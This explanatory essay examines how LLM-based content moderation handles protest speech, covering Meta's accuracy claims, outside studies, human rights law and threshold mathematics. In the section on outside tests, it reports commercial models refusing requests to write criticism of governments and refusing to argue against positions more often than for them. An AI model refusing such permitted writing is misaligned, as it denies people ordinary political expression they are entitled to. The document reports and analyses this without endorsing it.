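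In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem using the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 mph is a rule, while a ban on reckless driving is a standard, because somebody has to weigh the circumstances each time. They argue that Facebook's hate speech policy became more like a set of rules over the years, but that language models enforce it more like a standard. In effect, the models apply a vast number of small unwritten rules, which the researchers call "rules by the millions". In the coffin example, one of these might be that a drum makes a threat less likely.

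That flexibility could have kept up the Iranian cartoon, which was removed under a rigid formula. But it also means protesters can't predict from the published rule what the platform will allow. *Bending the Rules* makes a legal argument for this point, so it does not establish how often two similar posts get different decisions.

### How much does "13% fewer mistakes" mean?

In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, its newer AI systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content". They also found 10% more actual violations, according to the statement quoted by Harrison Dupré. Meta gave no sample size, list of languages or breakdown by rule with these figures.

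Meta had already given the Financial Times the same two figures in June, as Wallace reported in Fortune. Either the "latest" tests produced identical results or they were about five months old. It is also unclear which model the figures describe, because Meta has been moving from Gemini to Muse Spark.

If the figures are right, they show an improvement over human review in both missed violations and wrongful removals, whereas changing a threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which break a rule, and they catch 800 of these and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrongful removals would catch 880 and wrongly remove 87.

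If "mistakes" instead means the share of removals that are wrong, the model would wrongly remove about 94 posts, because it removes more posts overall. Either way, the gain is modest, and most of the original mistakes remain.

Average accuracy could also improve while accuracy on political posts declines. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, including 40 on 200 protest posts. A model makes 870 mistakes, which is 13% fewer, but 80 of them are on the protest posts. Meta's headline figure would be the same even though the model's error rate on protest posts is 40%, double the reviewers' 20%.

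Measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta judges new systems against its most experienced reviewers, so a model that copies a misunderstanding they share will appear accurate. People who know the language can all make the same mistake, as the four Burmese reviewers did in the coup case.

Meta reported in March 2026 that, in early tests, its new systems found twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This is a much larger gain than the 13%, but it provides little evidence of how well the systems judge dissent. A model could be excellent at detecting sexual solicitation and poor at judging political slogans, because the two tasks require different kinds of judgement.

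Wallace reports that some Meta employees have warned that the company is making the switch too fast and with too little oversight. One employee told the Guardian that they tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team had gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). These employees are unnamed and may mostly see the cases that go wrong, so their accounts can't refute Meta's average accuracy figures. But they identify a risk that those figures leave out, which is that fewer people remain to notice and correct a new kind of error.

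In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, raised a similar concern about platforms in general. It found that platforms had disclosed little about how they test their automated and crowdsourced systems, and called relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition", Wallace reported.

### What outside researchers have tested

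In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries, using four datasets, to five commercial moderation services: OpenAI's, Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and services from Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon. They could see only what each service returned, not how it worked.

All five moderation services missed too much implicit hate speech, which expresses contempt without slurs or other obvious terms. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, posts that argued against hatred, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. That would be a serious weakness during a march against racism, when many posts name the group.

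The study is good evidence about an earlier generation of tools. Its listed model dates are from 2023, and a service that returns scores for fixed categories differs from an LLM reviewer that reads a platform's own rule.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation and, as an older baseline, Perspective API. The test material contained three slurs that people use to attack a community and that its members also use to express pride. Members of those communities labelled which use was which.

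Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about how it handled reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang also argue that a clear policy makes it possible to correct a system's failures, but that definitions supplied with the post cannot provide the contextual judgement needed to do so. If so, platforms may not be able to fix a misread slogan by adding a sentence to the rule. The coffin post may be easier to judge because the cardboard and candles are visible, whereas the meaning of a reclaimed slur often depends on who is speaking.

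The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It did not test how the models judge other people's posts. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The Board sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply where the user appeared to be.

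When the models gave opinions, they were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters. That may be sensible advice for an individual, but it would be a bad reason to remove a protester's post, and a model might not distinguish between giving advice and moderating posts. Still, a model that refuses to write a flyer may leave somebody else's flyer online. The Board used only a few prompts and could not determine what caused the difference.

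*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether supposedly neutral text stays neutral when users ask for it in different languages. It found that the same model's answers on a topic leaned differently depending on the language. The models also refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. If moderation decisions also shift with language, a model could judge a protest post differently from its English translation, but the study did not test this.

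| Study | What it tested | Material | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Verdicts of five moderation services | Hate speech and similar harmless posts | 2023, where listed |
| Chance and Chang | Verdicts and reasoning of eight systems and Perspective API | Three slurs | Study published in November 2026 |
| Oversight Board | Writing by ten models | Criticism of governments and leaders | Includes Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded |
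| *Clash of Languages* | Writing by models from several providers | Political topics in several languages | Study published in November 2026 |

The wording of the instructions can matter, as well as the language they are written in. *Mod-Guide* (2026) cites earlier research in which telling a model to adopt a persona brought its answers closer to particular moderation goals. Wording could also make verdicts worse. For example, a platform that asks the model "Could this post be dangerous?" may remove more slogans than one that asks "Does this post break the rule?", even with the same model and rule.

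### Dialects and coded language

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It also says the new systems can adapt to regional slang, code words and the meanings of emoji. This could be a major improvement for places where Meta had few reviewers or no classifier. But wider coverage doesn't show that the systems are accurate, and Meta has published no error rates for Moroccan Arabic, Persian or Burmese.

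The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, has studied how moderation fails in languages with little training data. CDT (2025) compares its findings on Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which draw on interviews with social media users, digital rights advocates and others. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) is the Arabic study and covers the dialects of North Africa. In a summary, CDT's research director blamed inaccurate automated moderation partly on inadequate training data for these dialects and a lack of diversity in the teams that build language software. Thakur, in *New CDT research report*, adds that users disguise words because they fear political censorship, and band together in large groups to report posts because ordinary reporting doesn't work.

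Such group reports can look much like the organised false complaints that opponents file against activists. Interviews are good for finding out why moderation fails, but they cannot show how often a model misjudges a Moroccan post. The Arabic study also predates Meta's announcement of its new systems by 18 months. Meta could fairly reply that newer models handle dialects better, and the obvious way to support that claim would be to publish its results by dialect.

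Automated systems can make simple errors even in languages with plenty of training data. According to Wallace, President Lula's campaign complained during Brazil's 2026 election that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário", a prediction that his opponent would go to prison, into "Flávio future president". This was a translation error rather than a moderation decision, but a reviewer or model that relied on the translation would have mistaken an insult for support.

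One possible remedy is to give the model local knowledge along with the post. *Mod-Guide* does this for speech about Indigenous ethnic and religious minorities, using retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches material gathered from those communities and adds relevant passages to the model's instructions. A platform could do the same with protest slogans if someone who knows the movement kept the collection up to date, which may mean adding new slogans within hours of their first appearance.

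Local knowledge also helps to catch hateful posts that seem harmless. CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell warns that humour and disclaimers can disguise such posts. A model that has learned to allow more jokes and figurative language might therefore leave up more hateful posts along with more dissent.

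### Is protest always an edge case?

Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that language models have difficulty with protest speech because they learn from statistical patterns, which favour majority views, while protesters challenge the majority or the people in power. Movements that organise in secret or get little press coverage leave few traces in the training data. When the press does cover protests, it tends to focus on violence, so a model may learn to associate the two.

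Wisniak also identifies risks from outdated training data and from phrases such as "annihilate the enemy", which a classifier may treat as literal. A platform may also suppress a whole group because one member called for violence. Wisniak notes that human rights guidance favours acting against the individual where possible.

Wisniak accepts that more accurate models could help people organise peacefully, and that platforms could reduce the bias by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on labelled examples from their own users. That would work only if the labels were right, and Meta mislabelled the Burmese post that criticised China.

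The argument about outdated training data is weaker when the platform supplies current information with each post. A model does not need to have seen a slogan in training if its instructions explain the slogan correctly. The platform then needs staff to learn what the slogan means and write the explanation. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* mainly analyses risks, and several of its examples, including Myanmar and the removal of Palestinian posts, come from earlier systems. It gives good reasons to test for bias against protesters but does not measure that bias in current models.

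### The same mistake a thousand times

Two systems with the same error rate can have very different effects on a protest movement. Suppose five slogans each appear in 1,000 harmless posts. Human reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of misreading any post. A single model always classifies four of the slogans correctly and always misclassifies the fifth. Everyone whose post is removed appeals, either to a different person or to the same model with the same instructions.

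| | Human reviewers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 1,000, about 200 per slogan | 1,000, all with one slogan |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Still down after appeals | About 200 | 1,000 |

The two would score equally on an ordinary accuracy test. But people using the fifth slogan would have every post removed, and appealing would not help. An employee quoted in Bot Mutiny made the related point that automated systems can make mistakes at greater scale because they work faster than people.

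The difference is smaller than it appears in the table. Human reviewers follow the same instructions and may share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. Classifiers and matching banks also repeated errors long before language models were in use, as the Colombian police cartoon shows. A language model may also be less consistent than the table implies if small changes in a post alter its decision.

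One advantage of a shared mistake is that a company can correct it for everyone at once. Someone at Meta who learned what the fifth slogan meant could change the instructions and restore all 1,000 posts. With human reviewers, the company would have to find 200 scattered errors for each slogan. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and a movement with few members or no contacts at the company may wait a long time for a correction.

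Wisniak warns that a few companies control how language models moderate content, partly because the models cost so much to develop. The Oversight Board makes a similar point about political writing, where one model's refusals can affect every product built on it. If several platforms used the same model for moderation, they might all remove the same protest slogan. Using different instructions on each platform and local reviewers would make this less likely.

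### A test with real protest posts

None of the four studies in the table of tests evaluates an LLM reviewer's verdicts on real posts from a protest. The closest existing material is Magdy and colleagues' collection of 448 removed Arabic posts, but their annotators were checking Facebook's decisions, not a language model's. Researchers could run current models on the same posts, but the collection includes none that Facebook left up, so it could not show how much real incitement a model would miss.

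A better test would include removed and surviving posts from the same days, with their images and surrounding conversation. People who know the dialect and the protest would judge the posts, and the model would get the rule and instructions that the platform uses. The posts would also need to be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcome of a protest or the Oversight Board's ruling on a slogan in the test.

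Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 385 randomly chosen posts for each language and kind of error. An 80% chance of detecting a 13% reduction, from 10% to 8.7%, would take nearly 8,000 posts for the model and another 8,000 for the human reviewers. Fewer might be enough if both judged the same posts.

Meta has the posts and the models' instructions. After Meta's announcement in March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs urged the company to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also warned that the models still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

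The Oversight Board has since had early access to Meta's new system, but on confidential terms. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board is preparing guidance for the industry and has asked the public for evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how they perform in languages with little training data.

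## What does human rights law require of a moderator?

The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions by human rights law, which governments wrote to limit themselves. It requires anyone who restricts speech to have a clear public rule and a legitimate reason, and to choose the mildest measure that will work. These conditions are the standard for identifying rights errors.

### What the treaty protects

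The main source is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 170 states had ratified by 2018, according to *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018). David Kaye was then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression.

Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and share information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. A government may restrict expression only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.

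Under Article 20, governments must ban propaganda for war and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. These bans must also meet the conditions of Article 19. A chant against a president usually falls outside Article 20, because a president is not a national, racial or religious group. But a government can restrict a credible threat to kill the president under Article 19, because the threat endangers someone's life.

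Article 21 protects peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* extends this protection to gatherings that take place wholly or partly online, and to much of the online activity around a street protest, such as announcing it, communicating during it and broadcasting from it. A platform that deletes a live video of a march may therefore be interfering with the right to assemble as well as the right to speak.

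The Committee, which monitors how states apply the Covenant, wrote this guidance mainly for governments, but several of its principles are relevant to platforms' mistakes. The Committee presumes that an assembly is peaceful and does not blame everyone for isolated violence by a few. By the same reasoning, a platform should not hide a whole hashtag because some posts using it call for arson. The Committee does not count pushing, shoving or blocking traffic as violence, so a call to sit down in the road is not a call to violence.

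The Committee also treats flags and banners as generally legitimate, even when they recall a painful past. It allows restrictions in exceptional cases, where a symbol is directly and predominantly associated with incitement. A strict ban on showing an armed group's banner in a video of a march would be hard to justify under that standard.

### What companies have agreed to do

The Covenant does not bind companies directly. As Benesch explains in *But Facebook’s Not a Country* (2020), the UN commissioned a proposal to make corporations comply with human rights obligations, but never adopted it. John Ruggie, a professor appointed by the UN Secretary-General, then spent six years developing the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011.

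Under the Guiding Principles, which are not binding, companies should respect human rights. This includes looking for possible harm in advance, consulting the people affected and providing a remedy when harm occurs. If local law conflicts with human rights, a company should respect those rights as far as it can. Meta committed to the principles in a 2021 policy, and the Oversight Board uses the Covenant to interpret that commitment.

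Kaye noted that removing posts or suspending accounts during a protest could seriously affect people's political rights, and that companies might offer no remedy. His suggestions ranged from restoring a post and admitting the mistake to settlements for harm to someone's reputation.

### Three conditions for restricting speech

In an invented example, a user posts: "March to the minister's house, 14 Mill Lane, tonight at seven." The platform removes the post under a rule against "content that inflames tensions" and bans the user from posting for 30 days.

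**Legality** requires that people can find a rule and work out what it forbids, and that the rule doesn't give the people enforcing it unlimited discretion. A ban on speech that "inflames tensions" fails this test because it could cover almost any protest. A ban on publishing private home addresses would be much clearer. Secret rules also fail, which is partly why the Board criticised Meta's unpublished formula for "death to" statements.

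**Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve one of the purposes listed in Article 19, such as protecting the rights of others. Protecting the minister's safety and privacy therefore qualifies, but sparing the government embarrassment does not.

**Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be able to achieve its aim and must be the least intrusive way to do so. Its harm to speech must not outweigh its benefit. Here the platform could hide the post until the user deletes the address. That would protect the minister as well as permanent removal would, and people could still learn about the march. The 30-day ban is harder to justify because it also blocks everything else the user wants to say.

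A restriction has to pass all three parts of the test, and whoever imposes it has to show that it does. Under this standard, a platform cannot defend a removal just by reporting that a classifier gave the post a high score. The score might be evidence that the post broke a rule, but it does not show that the rule was clear or that a milder measure would have failed.

### One chant, posted twice

Incitement is the hardest part of the law to apply to a post. In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan proposes six factors for deciding whether incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime. Faith4Rights (2022) summarises the test as requiring all six. The Oversight Board also uses the factors as a guide in cases where nobody is accused of a crime,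 including the Iranian slogan case.

Suppose people are protesting against a cabinet dominated by politicians from their country's northern minority. They wave brooms and chant, "Sweep the northerners out!" Last week somebody burned two northern-owned shops in the capital. An unknown marcher posts a ten-second video of the chant. An hour later a provincial governor, who commands several hundred armed men, posts the same video with no caption.

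| Factor | The marcher's post | The governor's post | What a system has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Protest against the cabinet, a week after the arson | The same | Outside information |
| Speaker | No known position or influence | Holds office and commands armed men | Outside information, beyond what the profile shows |
| Intent | Probably wants the ministers to resign | May want his men to drive people out | Can only guess |
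| Content and form | Ambiguous chant, with brooms and no weapons | Identical | Can read it from the post |
| Extent | Public, 60 followers | Public, 400,000 followers, including his armed men | Has the audience figures, but needs outside information about who can act |
| Likelihood of harm | Low | Much higher | Can only guess, even with good outside information |

The marcher's post should stay up. The arson is a reason for caution, but the brooms and the subject of the protest suggest a demand for resignations. Few people are likely to see the post, too. The governor's post is much more dangerous because his followers include armed men who are used to taking his orders. There is a strong case for removing it quickly, since a warning label would do little to stop these men.

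A system that looks only at the video has to treat the two posts alike, because their content and form are identical. If a reviewer added the governor's video to a matching bank, the software would also delete the marcher's copy. It would delete a journalist's copy too, although the Rabat Plan distinguishes advocacy and incitement from merely distributing material.

An LLM reviewer could do better if the platform gave it the governor's position, the news about the shops and the number of followers, but it would still have to guess at intent. A court can question the governor and hear witnesses, while a moderator has only a video and perhaps a few seconds to decide. Under the Rabat Plan, a court may not convict someone who was only careless or reckless. A platform does not need to prove a crime before it removes a post, because removal does not send anyone to prison, but it should not describe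 its guess as a finding that the governor intended violence.

Likelihood is a forecast that can change after the decision. If armed men start attacking northerners that evening, the platform should look at the marcher's post again, even though the post hasn't changed. It should also review any decision to leave the chant up in other cities.

### Companies are not governments

Benesch objects that platforms cannot use this law "right off the shelf". Article 19 lets a government restrict speech to protect national security, for example, but Facebook has no national security to protect. The article also does not list profit as a reason for restricting speech, although companies make many decisions for commercial reasons.

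*The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (douek, 2021) develops the objection further. It argues that platforms have neither the democratic legitimacy nor the expertise to decide what public morals or public health require. Platforms also have ordinary business reasons to remove lawful material such as spam, and it is unclear how much weight the law lets them give those reasons. Kaye himself accepted in a later report that companies are not in the same position as governments to assess threats to national security and public order.

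Benesch proposes adapting human rights law, because the companies already govern more speech than any state does. She wants them to comply with it once someone has worked out which provisions fit. Kaye argued in 2018 that human rights law was a better global standard than the companies' own interests or varying national laws. Under his approach, a company may consider its size and how its service works when it decides what is necessary.

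The Oversight Board takes a similar approach in practice. It applies the three-part test to Meta's voluntary commitments, without claiming that Meta has a state's obligations. It relies on Kaye's argument that companies with such influence must ask the same kinds of questions about users' speech as states do.

The objection is weaker for protest posts than for some other kinds of speech. A platform can justify removing a threat by the need to protect people's lives, which is a legitimate aim for a company too. A government that wants a protest post removed is likely to cite national security, and a company that cannot assess that claim should be wary of acting on it. Kaye and Benesch both think human rights law would give companies firmer grounds for refusing improper requests, though Benesch concedes that it would not "work magic" on authoritarian governments.

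### A million decisions an hour

Human rights courts usually consider one person's speech at a time. douek argues that this approach suits platforms badly, because a system making billions of decisions inevitably makes mistakes. She thinks its designers need to decide which kinds of mistake they would rather make, and that existing human rights law gives them little help.

If a platform made a million decisions an hour and a person spent 30 minutes applying the six factors to each one, the platform would need 500,000 people working at any given moment, and no company is going to employ that many moderators. General Comment 37 makes the problem worse because the Committee wants restrictions on an assembly to be based on an assessment of the particular conduct involved, and presumes that blanket restrictions are disproportionate.

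But most posts do not need the full analysis. If only one decision in 1,000 involved a serious question of incitement, the same calculation would give 500 people working at any one time, which is still expensive but feasible for a large company. The weak point is the sorting, because if the software classifies the broom chant as a threat with high confidence, it may remove the post without sending it to any of those people.

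To answer the objection that appeals on every decision would cost too much, Kaye proposed that companies share the work through ombudsmen or an independent "social media council", modelled on the councils that hear complaints about the press. Such a council could hear selected complaints and gather evidence about recurring mistakes. He also wanted rigorous audits of automated moderation and more reviewers with local and linguistic expertise.

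The Oversight Board already uses single cases to ask for general instructions, as it did with the Iranian slogan. This answers part of Douek's objection, because a general instruction can account for context. But somebody has to choose the right case and write the instruction while the protest is still happening.

The law also gives some guidance about which mistakes to prefer. It requires whoever restricts speech to justify doing so, and it gives political speech particular protection, so a moderator who is unsure about an ordinary slogan should usually leave it up. However, the people a mob might attack also have rights. The law does not specify how many slogans a platform may wrongly remove to stop one real threat, so anyone training a model to apply the law has to choose that number.

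### How much the law leaves open

Experts can apply the same treaty and reach different answers. For example, European and Inter-American human rights systems take inconsistent approaches to checking material before users publish it, and Brenda Dvoskin argues in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) that Article 19 is compatible with both. According to douek, the EU's top court has accepted filters that block certain uploads, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint. The two systems therefore set no single rule for a global platform that uses a matching bank to stop uploads.

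Hate speech raises another conflict. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, points out that Article 20 requires governments to ban speech that American courts say the US government may not ban. Benesch adds that a treaty against racial discrimination seems to require much broader bans than the Covenant does, and she wants somebody to reconcile the two explicitly before companies apply them.

douek worries that companies will exploit this uncertainty. A platform could keep its existing rules, describe them in the language of human rights and gain a better reputation at little cost. Her evidence includes four human rights assessments that Facebook commissioned about its effects in developing countries. Together they were shorter than its civil rights audit in the United States, and Facebook responded mainly with promises of more staff, better language support and measures already under way. Those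 were sensible steps, but a company hardly needs an international treaty to think of them.

In an essay that Douek quotes, Kaye replied that the law is less vague than critics suggest. Companies can consult decisions of the European and Inter-American courts, national courts in democracies, and UN bodies. He also recommended that platforms publish their own "case law", so that users could see how a company had resolved earlier cases and object when it treated a similar post differently.

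The Board's published decisions do some of this for Meta, but they do not remove the disagreement. In the Odisha case, Board members applied the same test and disagreed about what was proportionate.

douek accepts that explaining a decision in this structured way is valuable even when it does not produce a single right answer. She doubts that human rights law adds much in easy cases, since Facebook should not need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. But Meta got some easy things wrong with the Iranian cartoon, including the unpublished rule and the unread appeal. Experts who disagree about upload filters could still agree that people should be able to read the rules and get a real answer to an appeal.

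The broom chant would still be hard to judge. One moderator might leave the governor's post up because his followers have never attacked anyone, while another might remove it because two shops have just burned. If both had to publish their reasons, people who know the province could at least tell them which fact they had misunderstood.

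## What would a rights-respecting moderator be built to optimise?

Software that removes posts automatically trades wrongful removals against missed threats at some rate, even if nobody chose that rate. A moderator built to respect rights would minimise the combined harm of these two errors, after people had openly chosen how much weight to give each. It would enforce only rules that were public and served a legitimate aim.

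### How the costs set the threshold

Suppose a wrongful removal does an amount of harm A and a missed violation does an amount B. A classifier gives a post a probability p of breaking the rule. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × A. If it leaves the post up, the expected harm is p × B. Removal does less harm when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as

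p > A / (A + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, gives an equivalent formula. It starts with a doctor who thinks leaving a cancer untreated is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy. That doctor should treat every patient with more than a 20% chance of having cancer. Either mistake would harm the patient, but on a social media platform, a wrongful removal mainly harms the person who posted, while leaving a harmful post up harms other people. Somebody therefore has to decide how much weight to give each side's interests.

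The formula can also be used to work out the relative weight that an existing threshold implies for each kind of error. When Meta reportedly lowered its threshold for hiding Palestinian comments from 80% to 25% in October 2023, it went from treating wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad as failing to hide a violating one to treating the failure as three times as bad.

### Nobody has agreed on A and B

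No one can look up the harm of deleting a video of police violence, or compare it with the harm of leaving up a call to burn a mosque. But any threshold a platform uses for removing posts implies a ratio between the harm of wrongly deleting posts and the harm of wrongly leaving them up, even if the platform refuses to choose one. Bakalar and colleagues note that many systems arrive at their trade-offs through heuristics, inertia and possibly mistakes. If a platform chooses the ratio openly, people can at least object to it.

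People also don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a wrongful removal is than a missed threat. Suppose one adviser thinks wrongly removing a slogan is twice as bad as missing a threat, and another thinks it is nine times as bad. Their thresholds are 67% and 90%, so they disagree only about posts that score between those figures. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) handled a similar uncertainty by weighting false alarms from 1 to 50 times as heavily as misses. The threshold that worked best on test data was consistently higher than the one the formula gave. Once a false alarm counted more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 100%, so the software was no longer useful for separating vandalism from ordinary edits. A platform might find that its classifier is too weak to remove political speech automatically at any threshold.

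A deeper objection is that rights cannot be traded off against each other, and that no number of slogans kept online can make up for a killing. This is a good reason not to treat every legal requirement as one more factor to weigh. If a rule is secret or has no legitimate aim, the platform should not enforce it, even against a post that certainly breaks it. But under a legitimate rule against incitement, the platform still has to decide how many times worse it is to miss a threat than to remove a harmless post. If it gave missed threats infinite weight, it would have to delete every post with any chance of being a threat.

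### When 80% does not mean 80%

The formula treats scores as true probabilities, which means that about 80 in 100 posts scoring 80% should break the rule. Researchers call a model with such scores calibrated, and many models are not. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested models that screen chatbot conversations and found that several, including three versions of Llama Guard, were overconfident.

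Even a calibrated classifier can become badly wrong in a crisis. In an ordinary week, 100 posts might score about 80%, and 80 of them might be real threats. If a protest then leads ten times as many people to use violent slogans figuratively, the same score covers 80 threats and 200 harmless posts, so the true probability that a post is a threat falls to 29%. A platform that removes posts at this score means to treat a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss. Without anyone deciding to change that, it now treats a miss as two and a half times as bad as a wrongful removal.

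The remedy is to check what the scores mean during the protest. Bakalar and colleagues measure the "prevalence at the threshold", which is the share of posts scoring close to the threshold that break the rule. They give more weight to the posts nearest the threshold, because a simple average would include too many lower-scoring posts and understate the share. During unrest, a platform could have people who know the slogans label a fresh sample every day. If only 29% of the posts near the threshold were violations, engineers would raise the threshold until the share returned to 80%.

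### When to ask a person

Human review adds a third option. Assume for now that reviewers are always right and that each review carries a penalty c, in the same units as A and B. Review is better than leaving a post up when p × B is greater than c, and better than removal when (1 − p) × A is greater than c. The platform should therefore send the post to a reviewer when p lies between c/B and 1 − c/A.

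With A = 4, B = 6 and c = 1, that range is 17% to 75%. Without reviewers, the platform would use a single threshold of 40%.

| Probability of a violation | Expected harm if left up | Cost of review | Expected harm if removed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 | Leave up |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 | Review |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Remove |

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of harmless posts and 10% of violations, the range shrinks to between 24% and 62%. If they all misunderstand a slogan in the same way, review may be useless for posts that use it.

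The burden of review, c, also rises when reviewers are busy, because each new post makes the others wait. If c doubles to 2, the range narrows to between 33% and 50%, and above 2.4 review is never the best choice. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise the usual practice of fixing two thresholds and sending everything between them to reviewers, because in a surge the queue can grow so long that posts do their harm before a reviewer sees them. Their method sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of relying on the software exceeds the estimated harm of lengthening the queue, which depends on how many similar posts are already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue.

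Lykouris and Weng also point out that software learns only from the posts that people review. If a classifier confidently misreads a new slogan, it may never send posts containing it for review, so the error may never be corrected. Their system reserves some review time for the posts the software would learn most from. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) examines how arbitrary choices in training affect a model's classifications. A platform could train several versions of its model and have a person review political posts on which they disagree.

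Cost estimates for hate speech moderation make it hard to argue that substantial human review is impossible, though companies may say that enough reviewers would cost too much. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated the cost of combining AI with human moderators paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power. Preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate speech in English would cost about 1.3% of a platform's global annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied would cost 7.9%. The second figure is a lot of money, and neither includes the cost of enforcing the other rules that affect protesters.

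### Actions milder than removal

The law's requirement to use the least intrusive effective measure fits into the same calculation. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes that human rights practice often treats hate speech as a spectrum and matches the response to the severity. A system that can only keep or delete a post cannot do this.

Suppose A is still 4 and B is still 6, but the platform can also use a warning screen that does 0.5 units of harm to a harmless post and prevents half the harm of a violation. The screen is better than doing nothing once the probability that a post is a violation exceeds 14%, and removal is better than the screen only above 54%. The platform would therefore put posts between 40% and 54% behind the screen instead of deleting them.

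The calculation favours milder measures only when they prevent enough of the harm. A warning screen might suit a graphic video from a hospital, where much of the harm comes from seeing it unexpectedly, but it would do little about a message telling a crowd which house to attack tonight. If the screen prevents only a tenth of the harm, it is never the best option in this example, and the removal threshold stays at 40%.

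The harm from demotion, which *TAR on Social Media* (2021) calls "soft moderation", is harder to quantify. The post stays available, but a user who doesn't know it was demoted cannot appeal the decision. A platform that counts demotion as almost harmless will use it too often. Demotion would be a much milder measure if the platform told the user and lifted it after a few hours unless a reviewer confirmed it.

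### Two languages and one classifier

A platform that promises to treat two language groups equally must still choose what "equally" means. Suppose each group publishes 100,000 posts, and the classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts in both languages.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 (1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Violations caught | 900 | 90 |
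| Harmless posts flagged | 99 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 90% | 47% |

A harmless post is equally likely to be removed in either language. But more than half the posts removed in Language 2 are harmless, compared with a tenth in Language 1. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the platform would have to cut the false positive rate in Language 2 to 0.01%, and the two languages would no longer have equal error rates.

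This conflict is mathematical, so a better-intentioned company cannot avoid it. Researchers worked it out during a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a scoring system can meet three fairness conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of violations. The conditions are that scores are calibrated in both groups, that harmless cases have the same average score in both groups, and that violations do too. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova,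 2017) likewise showed that several common fairness criteria cannot all hold when the rates differ.

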